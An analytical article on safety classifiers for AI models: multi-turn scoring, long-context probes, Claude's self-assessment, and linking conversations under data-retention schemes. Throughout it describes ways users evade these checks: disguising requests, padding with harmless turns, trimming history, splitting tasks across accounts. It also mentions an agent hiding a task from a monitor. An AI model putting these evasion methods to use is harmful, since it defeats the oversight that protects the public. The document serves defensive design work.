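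Keeping the request did cause errors. The finished system missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up some proposed code changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The 17% is a rough figure because the sample is small, but this kind of error matters for any classifier that treats a request as a reason to allow something.

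A classifier can also err because of its policy. According to Anthropic, the auto-mode classifier would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident with the malicious package, but only 7% of the internal research model's. The classifier was instructed not to block the intended activities of a security exercise, and the research model's transcript looked unusually like an ordinary exercise.

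Anthropic's cyber classifiers would have stopped all three incidents on which the company tested them. They block a wide range of offensive cyber work, so blocking the incidents didn't depend on whether the target was real. But they also flag so much legitimate security work that Anthropic leaves them off during its own cybersecurity evaluations. Where a false story is easy to invent and the possible harm is severe, a company may still prefer a policy that ignores the story.

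### Whether to keep an answer-only check

Cunningham and colleagues used the exchange classifier by itself because that was simpler. They note that a provider could also keep an output classifier as an extra layer of defence. They didn't test the two together, so their comparison doesn't show whether the extra layer is worth having.

The case for full replacement is practical. The exchange classifier already reads everything an output classifier would, and the provider has only one classifier to train, adjust and maintain. Every extra check also adds compute and false flags. If two classifiers each wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless exchanges, and they rarely flag the same ones, together they wrongly flag nearly 0.2%. To get back to 0.1%, the provider would have to raise the thresholds, and each classifier would then miss more attacks.

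The case for keeping the output classifier depends on whether it catches attacks that the exchange classifier misses. Suppose the exchange classifier misses 2% of attacks and the output classifier misses 10%. If their misses were independent, only 0.2% of attacks would get past both. If every attack that beat the exchange classifier also beat the output classifier, 2% would still get through, and the output classifier would add expense without stopping any more attacks.

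Cunningham and colleagues have some indirect evidence on this. Their probe's scores agreed less closely with those of a fine-tuned classifier than the scores of two fine-tuned classifiers agreed with each other, and combining the probe with a fine-tuned classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. But all of these classifiers read the whole exchange. These results show that different methods can produce different errors, but not whether two classifiers built with the same method would make different errors if one read only the answer.

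Zhu and colleagues tested an automated attack that gives a more specific reason to keep the answer-only check. It got past Anthropic's deployed exchange classifier on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests, depending on the model, and reduced the models' performance by less than 5%. Some elaborate ciphers also got through on 52% to 92% of the requests, but they reduced performance by about a third.

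Zhu and colleagues suspect that the automated attack influences the classifier while leaving the question intact, so that the model can answer as usual. If they are right, the harmful answer would be in plain language, and an output classifier should be able to interpret it correctly without the request. They didn't run an output classifier on these answers, so this remains a prediction. An attacker could respond by disguising the answer too, but that would bring back some of the loss in quality, at least with weaker models.

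The request classifier is easier to give up, because the exchange classifier does the same job when it scores the prompt. To decide whether to keep the output classifier, a team can collect the attacks that got past its exchange classifier, run the output classifier on the answers, and count how many it catches at a threshold ordinary users could tolerate. The count will probably overstate the output classifier's value, because the attackers didn't have to evade a classifier that reads only the answer. If it still catches few of the attacks, the compute would be better used for a larger exchange classifier.

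## Following a conversation over many turns

An exchange classifier judges one answer at a time, so it can miss a user who escalates gradually without ever getting a single answer harmful enough to flag. To catch this, a conversation classifier has to carry information from one turn to the next.

### What to carry from turn to turn

A provider can carry over the full transcript, the most recent turns, a summary, or just a running score. The table compares these options for a 50-turn conversation, assuming that each turn (a message and its answer) adds 800 tokens.

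| What carries over | What the classifier loses | Tokens it reads over 50 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | Nothing, though the telling lines may be a tiny part of the text | About 1,020,000, or 40,000 with caching |
| Last five turns | Everything older | About 192,000 |
| Summary of 300 tokens | Whatever the summary leaves out | About 55,000, plus the cost of writing the summaries |
| Running score | The reasons for the score | 40,000 |

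Rereading the full transcript at every turn takes a lot of computation, because in a 50-turn conversation the first message gets read 50 times. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that works this way, so its overhead grows with the conversation. It runs on the agent's own model, so it takes almost no extra memory. In the published measurements, it did not reuse the computation the agent had already stored, so the paper treats its overhead figures as an upper limit.

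With caching, processing the full transcript can take less computation than processing a window of recent turns. A cache only helps if the text starts the same way each time, and a sliding window starts at a different place on every turn. But the cached transcript still takes up memory, and the model still has to relate each new token to all the earlier ones.

A user can also easily get around a window. In the escalating bank fraud example, the user first asks which customers are easiest to fool. With a five-turn window, they only have to talk about something else for five turns before asking for the email.

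A summary keeps earlier material but may omit the part that matters. "The user is preparing a customer notice for a bank" accurately summarizes the fraud conversation but leaves out the one question that reveals the fraud. Exact quotations are safer. Pramod and colleagues tested a monitor in which one model call picks out quotations from the conversation so far and a second call scores them. It did about as well as a similar monitor that scored the full text. However, the first call still has to read the whole conversation, so this method doesn't reduce the amount of reading.

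A running score takes the least storage, but a system that keeps only the score can't reinterpret earlier messages. For example, a question about which customers rarely check a message's sender would get a low score because it could come from a marketing department. Once the user asks for an urgent notice in the bank's name, the question looks much worse, but the system can't rescore it. It would be better to store the score together with the few lines that contributed most to it.

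Some evidence suggests that giving a monitor more text can't replace keeping a cumulative suspicion score. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment from AI control, the study of how to contain agents that may be working against their operators. An agent spread a hidden task over a series of code changes. Monitors that just received more history missed it, and only a monitor that tracked how suspicion built up caught it.

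### When the customer supplies the history

In a chat app, the provider usually stores the conversation. Many API customers instead store it themselves and send the earlier turns with each new message. The classifier then gets only the turns the customer includes.

Most of the gaps this creates have innocent causes. Developers drop old turns to save money or to fit the model's input limit, and some replace them with a summary. But a customer who is running a fraud can also drop turns to hide it. The model needs only the latest draft to make the bank's notice more urgent, so the customer can delete the opening question without making the answer any worse, and the classifier loses its best evidence. The customer can also rewrite earlier turns, including the model's own answers.

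A provider could keep a running score on its own servers, where the customer can't edit it. The provider would first have to recognise that a new request continues an earlier conversation. It could match the opening text, but this fails if the customer trims or rewords that text. Some contracts also include *zero data retention*, meaning the provider does not keep requests and answers after processing them, so there may be no earlier text to match.

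A provider should therefore probably rely less on conversation classifiers for API traffic than it does in its own app. Even in the app, a user can reset the score by starting a new conversation, and solving that problem requires monitoring across conversations.

### Adding up weak evidence

Suppose about one conversation in 100,000 is an attempt at fraud, and a user takes ten turns to get a finished email. Each turn is three times as likely to appear in a fraud as in a harmless conversation. This is weak evidence, and even an ordinary question about how banks word their letters might provide it.

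For $n$ turns $x_1, \dots, x_n$, with $M$ for misuse and $H$ for harmless use, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(M \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}{P(H \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(H)} \times \prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_t \mid M)}{P(x_t \mid H)}$$

provided that the turns are independent once we know whether the conversation is misuse. Each fraction in the product is a *likelihood ratio*, here equal to 3.

A single-turn rule flags any turn whose own ratio is at least 1,000, while a cumulative rule multiplies the turns' ratios and flags the conversation once the probability of misuse reaches 10%.

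| Turn | Ratio of this turn | Odds of misuse so far | Probability of misuse | Single-turn rule | Cumulative rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.00003 to 1 | 0.003% | No flag | No flag |
| 5 | 3 | 0.0024 to 1 | 0.24% | No flag | No flag |
| 8 | 3 | 0.066 to 1 | 6.2% | No flag | No flag |
| 9 | 3 | 0.20 to 1 | 16% | No flag | Flag |
| 10 | 3 | 0.59 to 1 | 37% | No flag | Flag |

The single-turn rule would never flag this conversation, however long it went on. The cumulative rule flags it at turn 9, before the user gets the finished email. By turn 10 the odds that the conversation is harmful are about 0.6 to 1. It is still more likely to be harmless, so those odds might justify a closer look but hardly a ban.

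To apply the cumulative rule, a developer needs a likelihood ratio for each turn, and an ordinary classifier can supply one. If half of its training examples were harmful and its scores are well calibrated, a score of 0.75 means the turn is three times as likely under misuse as under legitimate use (0.75 divided by 0.25). In practice the system would add the logarithms of the ratios instead of multiplying the ratios, and it would have to store only the running total for each conversation.

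In theory, the cumulative rule also works much better for long conversations. If a single-turn classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless turns, and its errors are independent, it flags about 5% of harmless 50-turn conversations (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). To reduce that to 0.1% of conversations, the developer would have to cut the error rate per turn to about 0.002%. With the cumulative rule, if the ratios are correct, at most one harmless conversation in $c$ will ever reach a combined ratio of $c$, however long the conversation runs. This follows from Ville's inequality in probability theory. The 10% threshold in this example requires a combined ratio of about 11,000, so the rule would wrongly flag fewer than 0.01% of harmless conversations.

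### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The ratios in a real system won't be correct in this sense, because turns are not independent. A person who has asked one question about fraudulent emails is likely to ask another, whatever the reason. The second question therefore says much less about their purpose than the first. Each turn should be compared with what a harmless user would write next given the conversation so far:

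$$\frac{P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},\, M)}{P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},\, H)}$$

Suppose the first turn has a ratio of 3 but each later turn, judged in context, has a ratio of only 1.2. After ten turns the combined ratio is about 15 instead of 59,049, and the odds of misuse are about 1 to 6,500. A system that scored each turn separately and multiplied the results would overstate the odds by a factor of nearly 4,000. A classifier that judges the full transcript at once avoids the multiplication, but it has to learn from its training data how much each additional turn should count.

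Honest specialists are a bigger problem. Suppose one harmless conversation in 1,000 comes from someone like a bank's fraud analyst, whose turns look exactly like a criminal's. Ten million conversations would then include about 100 from criminals and 10,000 from specialists. Both groups reach the same score at the same turn, so only about one flag in a hundred is correct. The cumulative rule would put the probability that the user is a criminal at 37% by turn 10 and higher after that, but more turns of the same kind don't change the true odds. Only evidence that separates the two groups does, such as a request for real customers' addresses or a verified account at a bank.

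A user who knows about the score can also dilute it. If a harmless-looking turn has a ratio of 0.8, and the user adds one after each of the ten suspicious turns, the final odds drop from 0.59 to about 0.06 to 1. The user could also build up credit in advance with a long harmless opening. A common fix for this is to stop the score from falling below its starting value:

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ln r_t\right)$$

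Here $r_t$ is the ratio of turn $t$ and $S_0 = 0$. A harmless opening then can't offset later suspicious turns, although harmless turns placed between the suspicious ones still lower the score. The limit on false flags no longer holds, because every return to zero gives a harmless conversation another chance to drift over the threshold.

Letting old evidence fade keeps the score lower in long conversations. If the system multiplies the previous log score by 0.9 on every turn, ten turns with a ratio of 3 add up to a combined ratio of about 1,300, instead of 59,049 without fading. This protects people who use one conversation for months and occasionally ask something odd, but it also helps attackers who are patient enough to space out their suspicious requests.

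### Monitors for split tasks

Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2025) built a set of test conversations for this problem, along with several "lightweight sequential monitors", which are prompted language models that track a conversation as it grows. The part for agents, which Pramod and colleagues reused, splits each of 582 harmful tasks into three to 13 requests that look harmless, with a median of seven. It also includes 583 harmless sequences for comparison. Chen, Joshi and colleagues also found that mixing in unrelated harmless requests made the harmful task harder to recognise, as expected from the padding arithmetic.

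The original data contained only the user's side, so Pramod and colleagues had a Gemma 4 model write the agent's messages and simulate the results of its tools. They then ran the 2025 monitors alongside their own, using the same Gemma model for all of them and limiting false positives to 10%.

| Monitor | What it reads | What it judges | Recall | First flag at the right time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
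| Single message | The agent's latest message | The action in that message | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| Full history, intent | Every message so far | What the tasks add up to | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| Full history, action | Every message so far | The agent's latest action | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Quotations | Extracts from the history | The extracts | 93.2% | 49.5% |
| 2025 monitor | User messages and tool results so far | The chance of a harmful goal | 94.4% | 13.6% |
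| 2025 monitor with step-by-step reasoning | User messages and tool results so far | The chance of a harmful goal | 94.9% | 26.1% |

The single-message monitor is best compared with the one that judges the latest action with the full history, because both judge the agent's action. Adding the history cut the share of missed attacks from 21.6% to 5.7%. That is a large gain, but the single-message monitor still did better than one might expect on attacks designed to look harmless one piece at a time. This is probably because it reads what the agent does, and in many of these runs the agent takes an openly harmful step well before the end. A classifier that got only the user's latest request would probably miss more.

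In the last column, a flag counts as timely if it comes between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the goal, a period that usually covers about ten messages. Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early. This measure understates how well the monitor that judges intent performs, because most of its early flags fell on the user's message just before the agent's first harmful step, which is an excellent place to stop if the aim is to prevent harm. After adjusting for this, Pramod and colleagues found that the intent monitor did about as well as the monitor that judges actions.

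Other early flags are harder to defend. Many came at preparatory steps that did no direct harm, and in one of 21 cases the researchers inspected, the conversation contained nothing harmful up to that point. The published timing figures are also somewhat too favorable, because the researchers picked the best threshold on the same data they evaluated on. With thresholds fixed in advance, the share of timely flags fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

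The choice of what the monitor judges matters even more when the harmful instruction comes from a tool result instead of the user. The researchers compared runs in which the agent obeyed an injected instruction with runs in which it ignored one. The monitor that judged intent ranked an obedient run above one that ignored the instruction only 52% of the time, which is close to chance. Given the same history, the monitor that judged the agent's latest action ranked them correctly 98.5% of the time. Both kinds of run contain the same malicious text, so only the agent's behaviour distinguishes them.

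All of these monitors perform poorly on refusals. Pramod and colleagues took harmful runs and changed the ending so that the agent declined at its first chance to do harm. With most of the models they tried, the monitors that judge actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of these runs, and the monitor that judges intent typically gave the refusal itself a score of 8 or 9 out of 10. They count these flags as false positives because no harm was going to follow. That makes sense for a classifier that blocks answers, since blocking a refusal achieves nothing, but it makes less sense for a running score. Someone who has just tried to get help with a fraud may well reword the request on the next turn, and a system that kept no record of the attempt would start again from zero.

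These results are weak evidence of how such monitors would perform in production. The 10% limit on false positives is far too loose for live traffic. One model wrote all the agents' messages, and language models decided where the harm began. When a second model labelled 40 of the runs, it chose exactly the same message in 67.5% of them. Nobody in the main test was trying to fool the monitor.

### Harm buried in a long context

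Keeping the full transcript helps only if the classifier can still find the harmful part. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how classifiers at Google DeepMind failed to do this. Researchers there trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read only the input, not the model's answers.

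The simplest probe gives each token a score and takes the average. Suppose a harmful request has 200 tokens that each score 4, and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 500 tokens, the average is 1, which is above a flagging threshold of 0. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the same request gives an average of −0.999, almost the same as the −1 a harmless prompt would get.

Kramár and colleagues tested this with prompts close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. They put short harmful requests before, after or inside a large amount of ordinary code. The averaging probe missed 99% of these requests.

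Their solution is to score short stretches of text and keep the highest result. For a stretch of ten tokens ending at token $t$, the probe computes a weighted average of the token scores $v_j$:

$$\bar v_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}, \qquad \text{score} = \max_t \bar v_t$$

The weights $\alpha_j$ also depend on the activations, so the probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily. In the example above, the highest stretch score is 4 whether the prompt has 500 tokens or 900,000. But the longer prompt has about 900,000 such stretches, and each one could trigger a false flag.

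| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn security talk flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Probe, weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Probe, highest ten-token stretch | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
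| Probe, weighted average, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with written instructions | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

The researchers chose the probe with ten-token stretches for their further experiments. It missed 3% of the long attacks even though they had trained it only on shorter inputs. A probe trained on long prompts did slightly better, but the training cost 22 times as much because the activations for the full set did not fit into the chips' memory and had to be moved in and out during training. For most teams, using the better way of combining scores would be more practical than training on long prompts.

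Its false positive rate of 1.2% on harmless long prompts is still about ten times higher than a 0.1% limit for blocking live traffic would allow. The test also hides a complete harmful request in one place, so it doesn't show whether a probe would find a request scattered across a million tokens.

Multi-turn attacks were much harder to detect than long ones. The multi-turn attacks were synthetic conversations that began with harmless or ambiguous security questions and became openly malicious over several turns. The chosen probe missed 26% of them, although its training data included conversations of this type. The probe uses the score of the highest-scoring stretch, which does not add up evidence over turns. Gemini's activations at each token do reflect the earlier text, so the probe can benefit from context, but only to the extent that those activations already represent how the turns are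 related.

The harmless conversations in the last column pose the same problem as the fraud analyst's, but in a cyber setting, because the researchers designed them to develop like attacks without ever turning malicious. The probe that takes the highest moving average caught nearly all the multi-turn attacks but also flagged three in four of these harmless conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, judging the prompts from written instructions, missed half as many attacks as the chosen probe but flagged more of the harmless conversations. No classifier in the table kept both error rates below 10%.

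The figures for harmless conversations are rough. All the published rates are multiples of one in 61, so the test set seems to have contained only 61 conversations, and the chosen probe's 11.5% would be seven of them. The true rate could easily lie between 6% and 22%. Kramár and colleagues also set the thresholds without using any multi-turn conversations, and weighted false positives on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. A developer who cared mainly about escalation could give missed attacks more weight, but would then flag more security professionals.

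### Claude's assessment of its own conversations

Anthropic uses the protected model as a conversation classifier. Since June 2026, Claude has judged the safety of a conversation right after generating each response, in a system that Anthropic calls *self-assessment*. Business Today, an Indian business magazine, reports that the system covers a large share of Claude's traffic and every Claude model released since Fable 5. The assessment, which users don't see, can record why Claude flagged the conversation, the category of harm, how urgent the case is and whether Claude refused.

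This design avoids most of the extra computation needed to process the full transcript, because Claude has already processed the conversation in order to answer. The system adds a hidden instruction and lets the model continue from there. According to *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, a report in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, each check takes only about ten extra tokens and adds less than 2% to computing costs, compared with about 24% for Anthropic's earlier safeguards. The comparison slightly favors the new system, because the earlier safeguards used classifiers that could stop an answer, while self-assessment only marks conversations for later review.

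In the most quoted result for Claude Fable 5, self-assessment found 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, according to Business Today. Prothom Alo reports the figure as 78% of harmful conversations, but it excludes any that the expensive classifier missed. If that classifier caught 80% of all harmful conversations, self-assessment's true recall could be anywhere from 62% to 82%, depending on how many of the remaining 20% it found. For high-priority conversations the figure is 94%, which is encouraging because missing those would matter most.

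The reported false positive rate is 1%. If this means 1% of harmless conversations, and one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, then out of ten million conversations self-assessment would flag about 7,800 harmful ones and 99,900 harmless ones, or 13 false flags for every correct one. If the 1% applied to each check instead, long harmless conversations would be more likely to be flagged than short ones, since Claude repeats the check after every answer. Either way, this rate is far too high for automatic blocking but may be workable as a first filter for further review.

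Mariaccia and colleagues found that models often answer requests that they would judge harmful, so a model that has just given a harmful answer can still recognise the harm when asked a separate question about it. Self-assessment also doesn't depend on a fixed list of rules. Prothom Alo reports that in one test, Anthropic left certain examples of fraud and cyberattacks out of the training data, and Claude still detected 90% of them. This suggests that Claude can recognise some kinds of misuse it was not trained to find, although the test doesn't show how it handles a user who is trying to hide the misuse.

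The weakness is that the same model both answers and judges. A false story that persuades Claude to help may also persuade it when it assesses the conversation moments later. Anthropic's own monitor made a similar mistake when it read Mythos 5's claims that its internet access was simulated. Anthropic acknowledges that self-assessment may miss harmful activity, particularly when users try to get around its safeguards, and still relies on separate real-time classifiers for blocking.

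Even without blocking anything, the system can expose large-scale abuse. According to Prothom Alo, in August 2026 it identified more than 100,000 incidents related to child sexual abuse connected to a single customer, and Anthropic reported them to law enforcement. The count doesn't show how many of those requests Claude refused or other safeguards stopped at the time.

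## Linking separate conversations and accounts

A conversation classifier has no information from a user's earlier conversations, but the user can save each answer and build on it later. In the split version of the bank fraud, they might ask in one conversation which customers rarely check who sent an email, have the model draft a service notice in a second, and get a script for sending bulk email in a third. A conversation classifier would rightly pass all three, so only cross-conversation monitoring can connect them.

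### Tasks spread over agents and accounts

Agents make it easier to split up an attack because the attacker no longer has to divide the work by hand. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report documents such an operation against about 50 organisations. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, one AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

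An agent that receives a delegated task may be given no information beyond that task. Its transcript then looks like a routine technical job that a legitimate administrator might request. The saved credentials cause a similar problem over time, because the attacker can use them to resume the work in a new session, while a conversation classifier starts again without the evidence from the previous one.

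Spreading activity across many accounts hides its volume. The same threat report covers a case of distillation, the training of one model on another model's answers. Moise (2026), in *Hackerii lasă AI-ul să lucreze în locul lor. Avertismentul Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic tied more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to over 3,500 accounts it considered fraudulent. That is an average of about 43,000 exchanges per account, which a busy company could easily produce. The individual questions may also have been ordinary, so Anthropic must have detected the operation through something the accounts had in common.

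### Choosing what links the records

The provider first has to decide which records belong together. Every possible link misses some connections and creates some false ones.

| Link | What it misses | Whom it wrongly joins |
|---|---|---|
| Account | One person with several accounts | People who share a login |
| Organisation or API key | A group that has registered several organisations | Everyone who uses the same company's product |
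| Payment details | People who pay with different cards | Customers of the same reseller |
| Similar content | Parts of a split task that don't resemble each other | People who use the same template |

The arithmetic from the previous section shows how much the quality of a link matters. There, one conversation in 100,000 was misuse, and each of ten turns was three times as likely under misuse as under harmless use. Now suppose the user puts each turn in its own conversation. Let $\lambda$ be the probability that a linked conversation really comes from the same person, and $r$ its likelihood ratio. If it comes from a stranger instead, it says nothing about this user, so its ratio is 1. Each linked conversation therefore multiplies the odds of misuse by

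$$\lambda r + (1-\lambda)$$

| Chance that each link is right | Ratio added by each linked conversation | Combined ratio after ten conversations | Odds of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0 | 59,049 | 0.59 to 1 |
| 90% | 2.8 | About 31,700 | 0.32 to 1 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1,536 | 0.015 to 1 |
| 10% | 1.2 | About 15 | 0.00015 to 1 |

Compared with perfect links, links that are right nine times in ten cut the odds by about half, and links that are right half the time make them nearly 40 times lower. The formula also requires an accurate estimate of how reliable the links are. A system that treats every link as certain would apply the full ratio of 3 to other people's conversations, and would hold one person responsible for what ten people wrote.

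### One key and thousands of people

This mistake is most likely with business customers. A company that builds a product on an AI model may send all its users' requests under one API key, so those users look like a single very active customer to the provider.

Suppose that in any month 1% of harmless users ask how people check the sender of an email, 1% want help with the wording of bank notices, and 1% ask for a bulk email script. If these are independent, one harmless person in a million does all three. But on a key shared by $m$ people, the three requests can come from three different people, and the chance that all of them turn up is

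$$\left(1 - 0.99^{m}\right)^3$$

A rule that would almost never flag an innocent person would still flag about 25% of innocent businesses with 100 people and over 99.9% of those with 1,000.

The business can attach a pseudonymous identifier for each user, so that the provider can link requests by person. This relies on the business being honest, since it could instead send a new identifier with every request. The platform behind the chikungunya grant application had hidden where its traffic came from altogether.

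A provider without user identifiers can still compare a key's current use with its past use. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes thefts of enterprise customers' credentials that are hard to detect without monitoring for abnormal behaviour. If a mortgage adviser's office has used a key for a year and someone then uses it to probe servers for a night, the provider can see that the key's use has changed, even if it can't tell which user is responsible.

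Similar content works well for linking repeated attempts. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. The variations are easy to group because they resemble each other. The parts of the bank fraud don't, so a system would have to link them by a shared detail, such as the name of the bank.

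Matching by content also gets harder as records accumulate. A million conversations a day make about 500 billion pairs, so even a false match rate of one in a billion would create about 500 false links. Thirty days of conversations would make about 900 times as many pairs and create about 450,000 false links. A provider would probably link conversations by similar content only when something else also connected them, such as payment details or timing.

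### From single conversations to a case

Reading all the linked transcripts together would take a lot of computation, so the provider can score or summarise each conversation first. The summaries have to keep the details that connect the conversations, such as the name of the bank in the fraud.

The system then looks for conversations that reveal more together than separately. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* includes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect. Together the questions suggest preparation for a cyberattack, but they could also come from a security consultant the company has hired to test its defences. A reviewer therefore needs the original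 passages and some information about the account.

The search for patterns also has to run often. One of the attacks in Anthropic's report hit an online software provider. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic tightens safeguards to prevent AI-powered phishing and data theft by hackers* (2026), the attackers took data belonging to about 200 of the provider's customer organisations, along with more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, in about 34 hours. A nightly search would have had one or two chances to catch them before they finished. It would be better to rerun the search on a group of linked records whenever a new conversation raises that group's score.

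### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Linking conversations and accounts requires records, and the provider keeps none for customers with zero data retention. A classifier can still check each of their requests as it arrives, but it can't compare that request with earlier ones.

Anthropic responded by requiring 30 days' retention of prompts and outputs for its strongest models, the Mythos class, which includes Claude Fable 5. The rule took effect on June 9, 2026, on every platform that offers these models. Consumer plans were unaffected because Anthropic already kept their data. Organisations that had negotiated zero retention had to switch it off wherever they wanted to use the models. For customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the retained data stays in the cloud provider's environment.

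By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

A fixed window limits what the monitoring can find. The split tasks that Chen, Joshi and colleagues built had a median of seven parts. A user who asked for one part a week would take 42 days to request all seven, and a 30-day window would never include more than five of them. The provider could keep short summaries or scores for longer, but then it would retain information about the customer after the promised deletion.

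The September threat report supports Anthropic's claim that serious misuse runs across sessions and accounts, but it is weaker support for a rule about these particular models. Anthropic disrupted the reported activity between December 2025 and August 2026, and only one case, which involved distillation, included Fable or Mythos-class models. In the other cases, the attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, which the rule doesn't cover. The rule presumably rests on Anthropic's forecast that the same methods would do more damage with a stronger model, which seems plausible.

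### Leaving the records with the customer

OpenAI proposed a different arrangement on August 19, 2026, in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Private Safety Processing, as the company calls it, adds a second stage to the checks that already judge each interaction separately:

1. The content goes into storage that the customer controls, or into OpenAI's storage under encryption keys that the customer controls.
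2. Automated systems read related interactions together and look for patterns of misuse.
3. If they find one, OpenAI receives only a category and a severity. The customer gets the full alert.
4. OpenAI decides whether to enforce its rules. The customer can investigate in its own records, and can choose to send OpenAI some of the content if it wants to appeal.

*OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, dates the start of the rollout to September. OpenAI had promised a technical white paper that same month. The paper has evidently been published, because OpenAI's developer documentation now refers customers to the paper's Appendix A for details on how retained content stays out of human review.

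Anthropic then changed course and worked with more than 100 customers on Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which went into public beta in November 2026. Customers can now keep activity data in their own cloud accounts, under their own keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of stolen credentials or serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons capabilities. When they find a pattern, they create what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. Help Net Security reports that a case contains no prompts or responses, and that the customer's security team can fetch it from storage or feed it into its existing software for tracking security alerts.

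| | Anthropic's 30-day retention | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the content | Anthropic or the cloud provider | The customer, or OpenAI under the customer's keys | The customer |
| Who can read it | Automated systems, and approved reviewers after a flag | Automated systems and the customer | Automated systems and the customer |
| Who receives the flag | Anthropic | The customer in full, OpenAI as a category and severity | The customer |
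| Who acts on it | Anthropic | OpenAI decides on enforcement, the customer investigates | The customer investigates |

The last column describes a customer that has switched on every option, including customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud provider, not Anthropic, runs the monitoring, and the data never leaves that provider's environment.

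OpenAI's staff normally do not see content from customers under Private Safety Processing, but that column has exceptions too. According to OpenAI's documentation, the company can withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models after giving written notice. Under the milder alternative, Private Retention, OpenAI keeps encrypted content on its own infrastructure and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. Under the stronger one, Safety Retention, staff may read content that the classifiers have flagged. OpenAI reserves this for cases where it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Images that may show child sexual abuse go to manual review under all of these arrangements.

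According to the documentation, under Private Retention OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review. Sampling helps protect privacy but makes split tasks harder to detect, because their parts are designed not to be flagged. If OpenAI sampled 10% of requests, a hypothetical rate, it would have only about a 15% chance of keeping at least two parts of a task split into seven, the minimum needed to link them.

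### When the customer is the one misusing the model

Sending the flag to the customer works well if the customer is the victim. A bank, for example, wants to know if an employee is preparing a fraud or a thief is using its API key, and it can check the flag against personnel files and access logs that the AI company doesn't have.

Leaving the records and alerts with the customer works badly if the customer is the culprit. The studio behind the fake dating personas, described earlier, was the customer, and it would have learned from an alert to its security team which behaviour to change. A customer could also delete or edit the records, so the provider would need to detect missing records and treat them as suspicious.

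OpenAI's design handles this case better because OpenAI learns that something is wrong and can act without the customer's agreement, though it has little more than a label to act on. If a customer insists that a severe cyber flag came from authorised testing and declines to share the transcripts, OpenAI can either believe the customer or cut off what may be an honest business. Under the design in Anthropic's announcement, the flags go directly to the customer. The announcement doesn't specify how much Anthropic learns from them, or whether that would be enough to justify suspending an account.

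Both companies reduce the risk by limiting who gets these terms. OpenAI approves customers for zero retention individually, and Anthropic's system is for eligible organisations. These eligibility criteria partly replace monitoring, because a large bank, for example, is unlikely to be running romance scams. The case for customer-held records therefore gets weaker as a provider extends them to smaller and less familiar companies.

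The distillation operation used thousands of accounts, each of which might have looked unremarkable on its own. If each customer's records are stored separately under separate keys, monitoring can find such a pattern only by combining information from many customers. OpenAI lists coordination across accounts among the risks it wants to detect, and Anthropic also describes linking activity across accounts, but neither company explains in its announcement whether this includes accounts belonging to different customers.

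### The privacy objection

For a bank, hospital or law firm, having another company store copies of its prompts is a liability, whatever the reason for storing them. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that retention by the provider is awkward to approve under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and under the rules for health and financial records. Anthropic's customers raised similar concerns. Some would have had to rewrite contracts and notify their own clients that a new company was holding their data. Others work under rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and an outside reviewer might not meet them.

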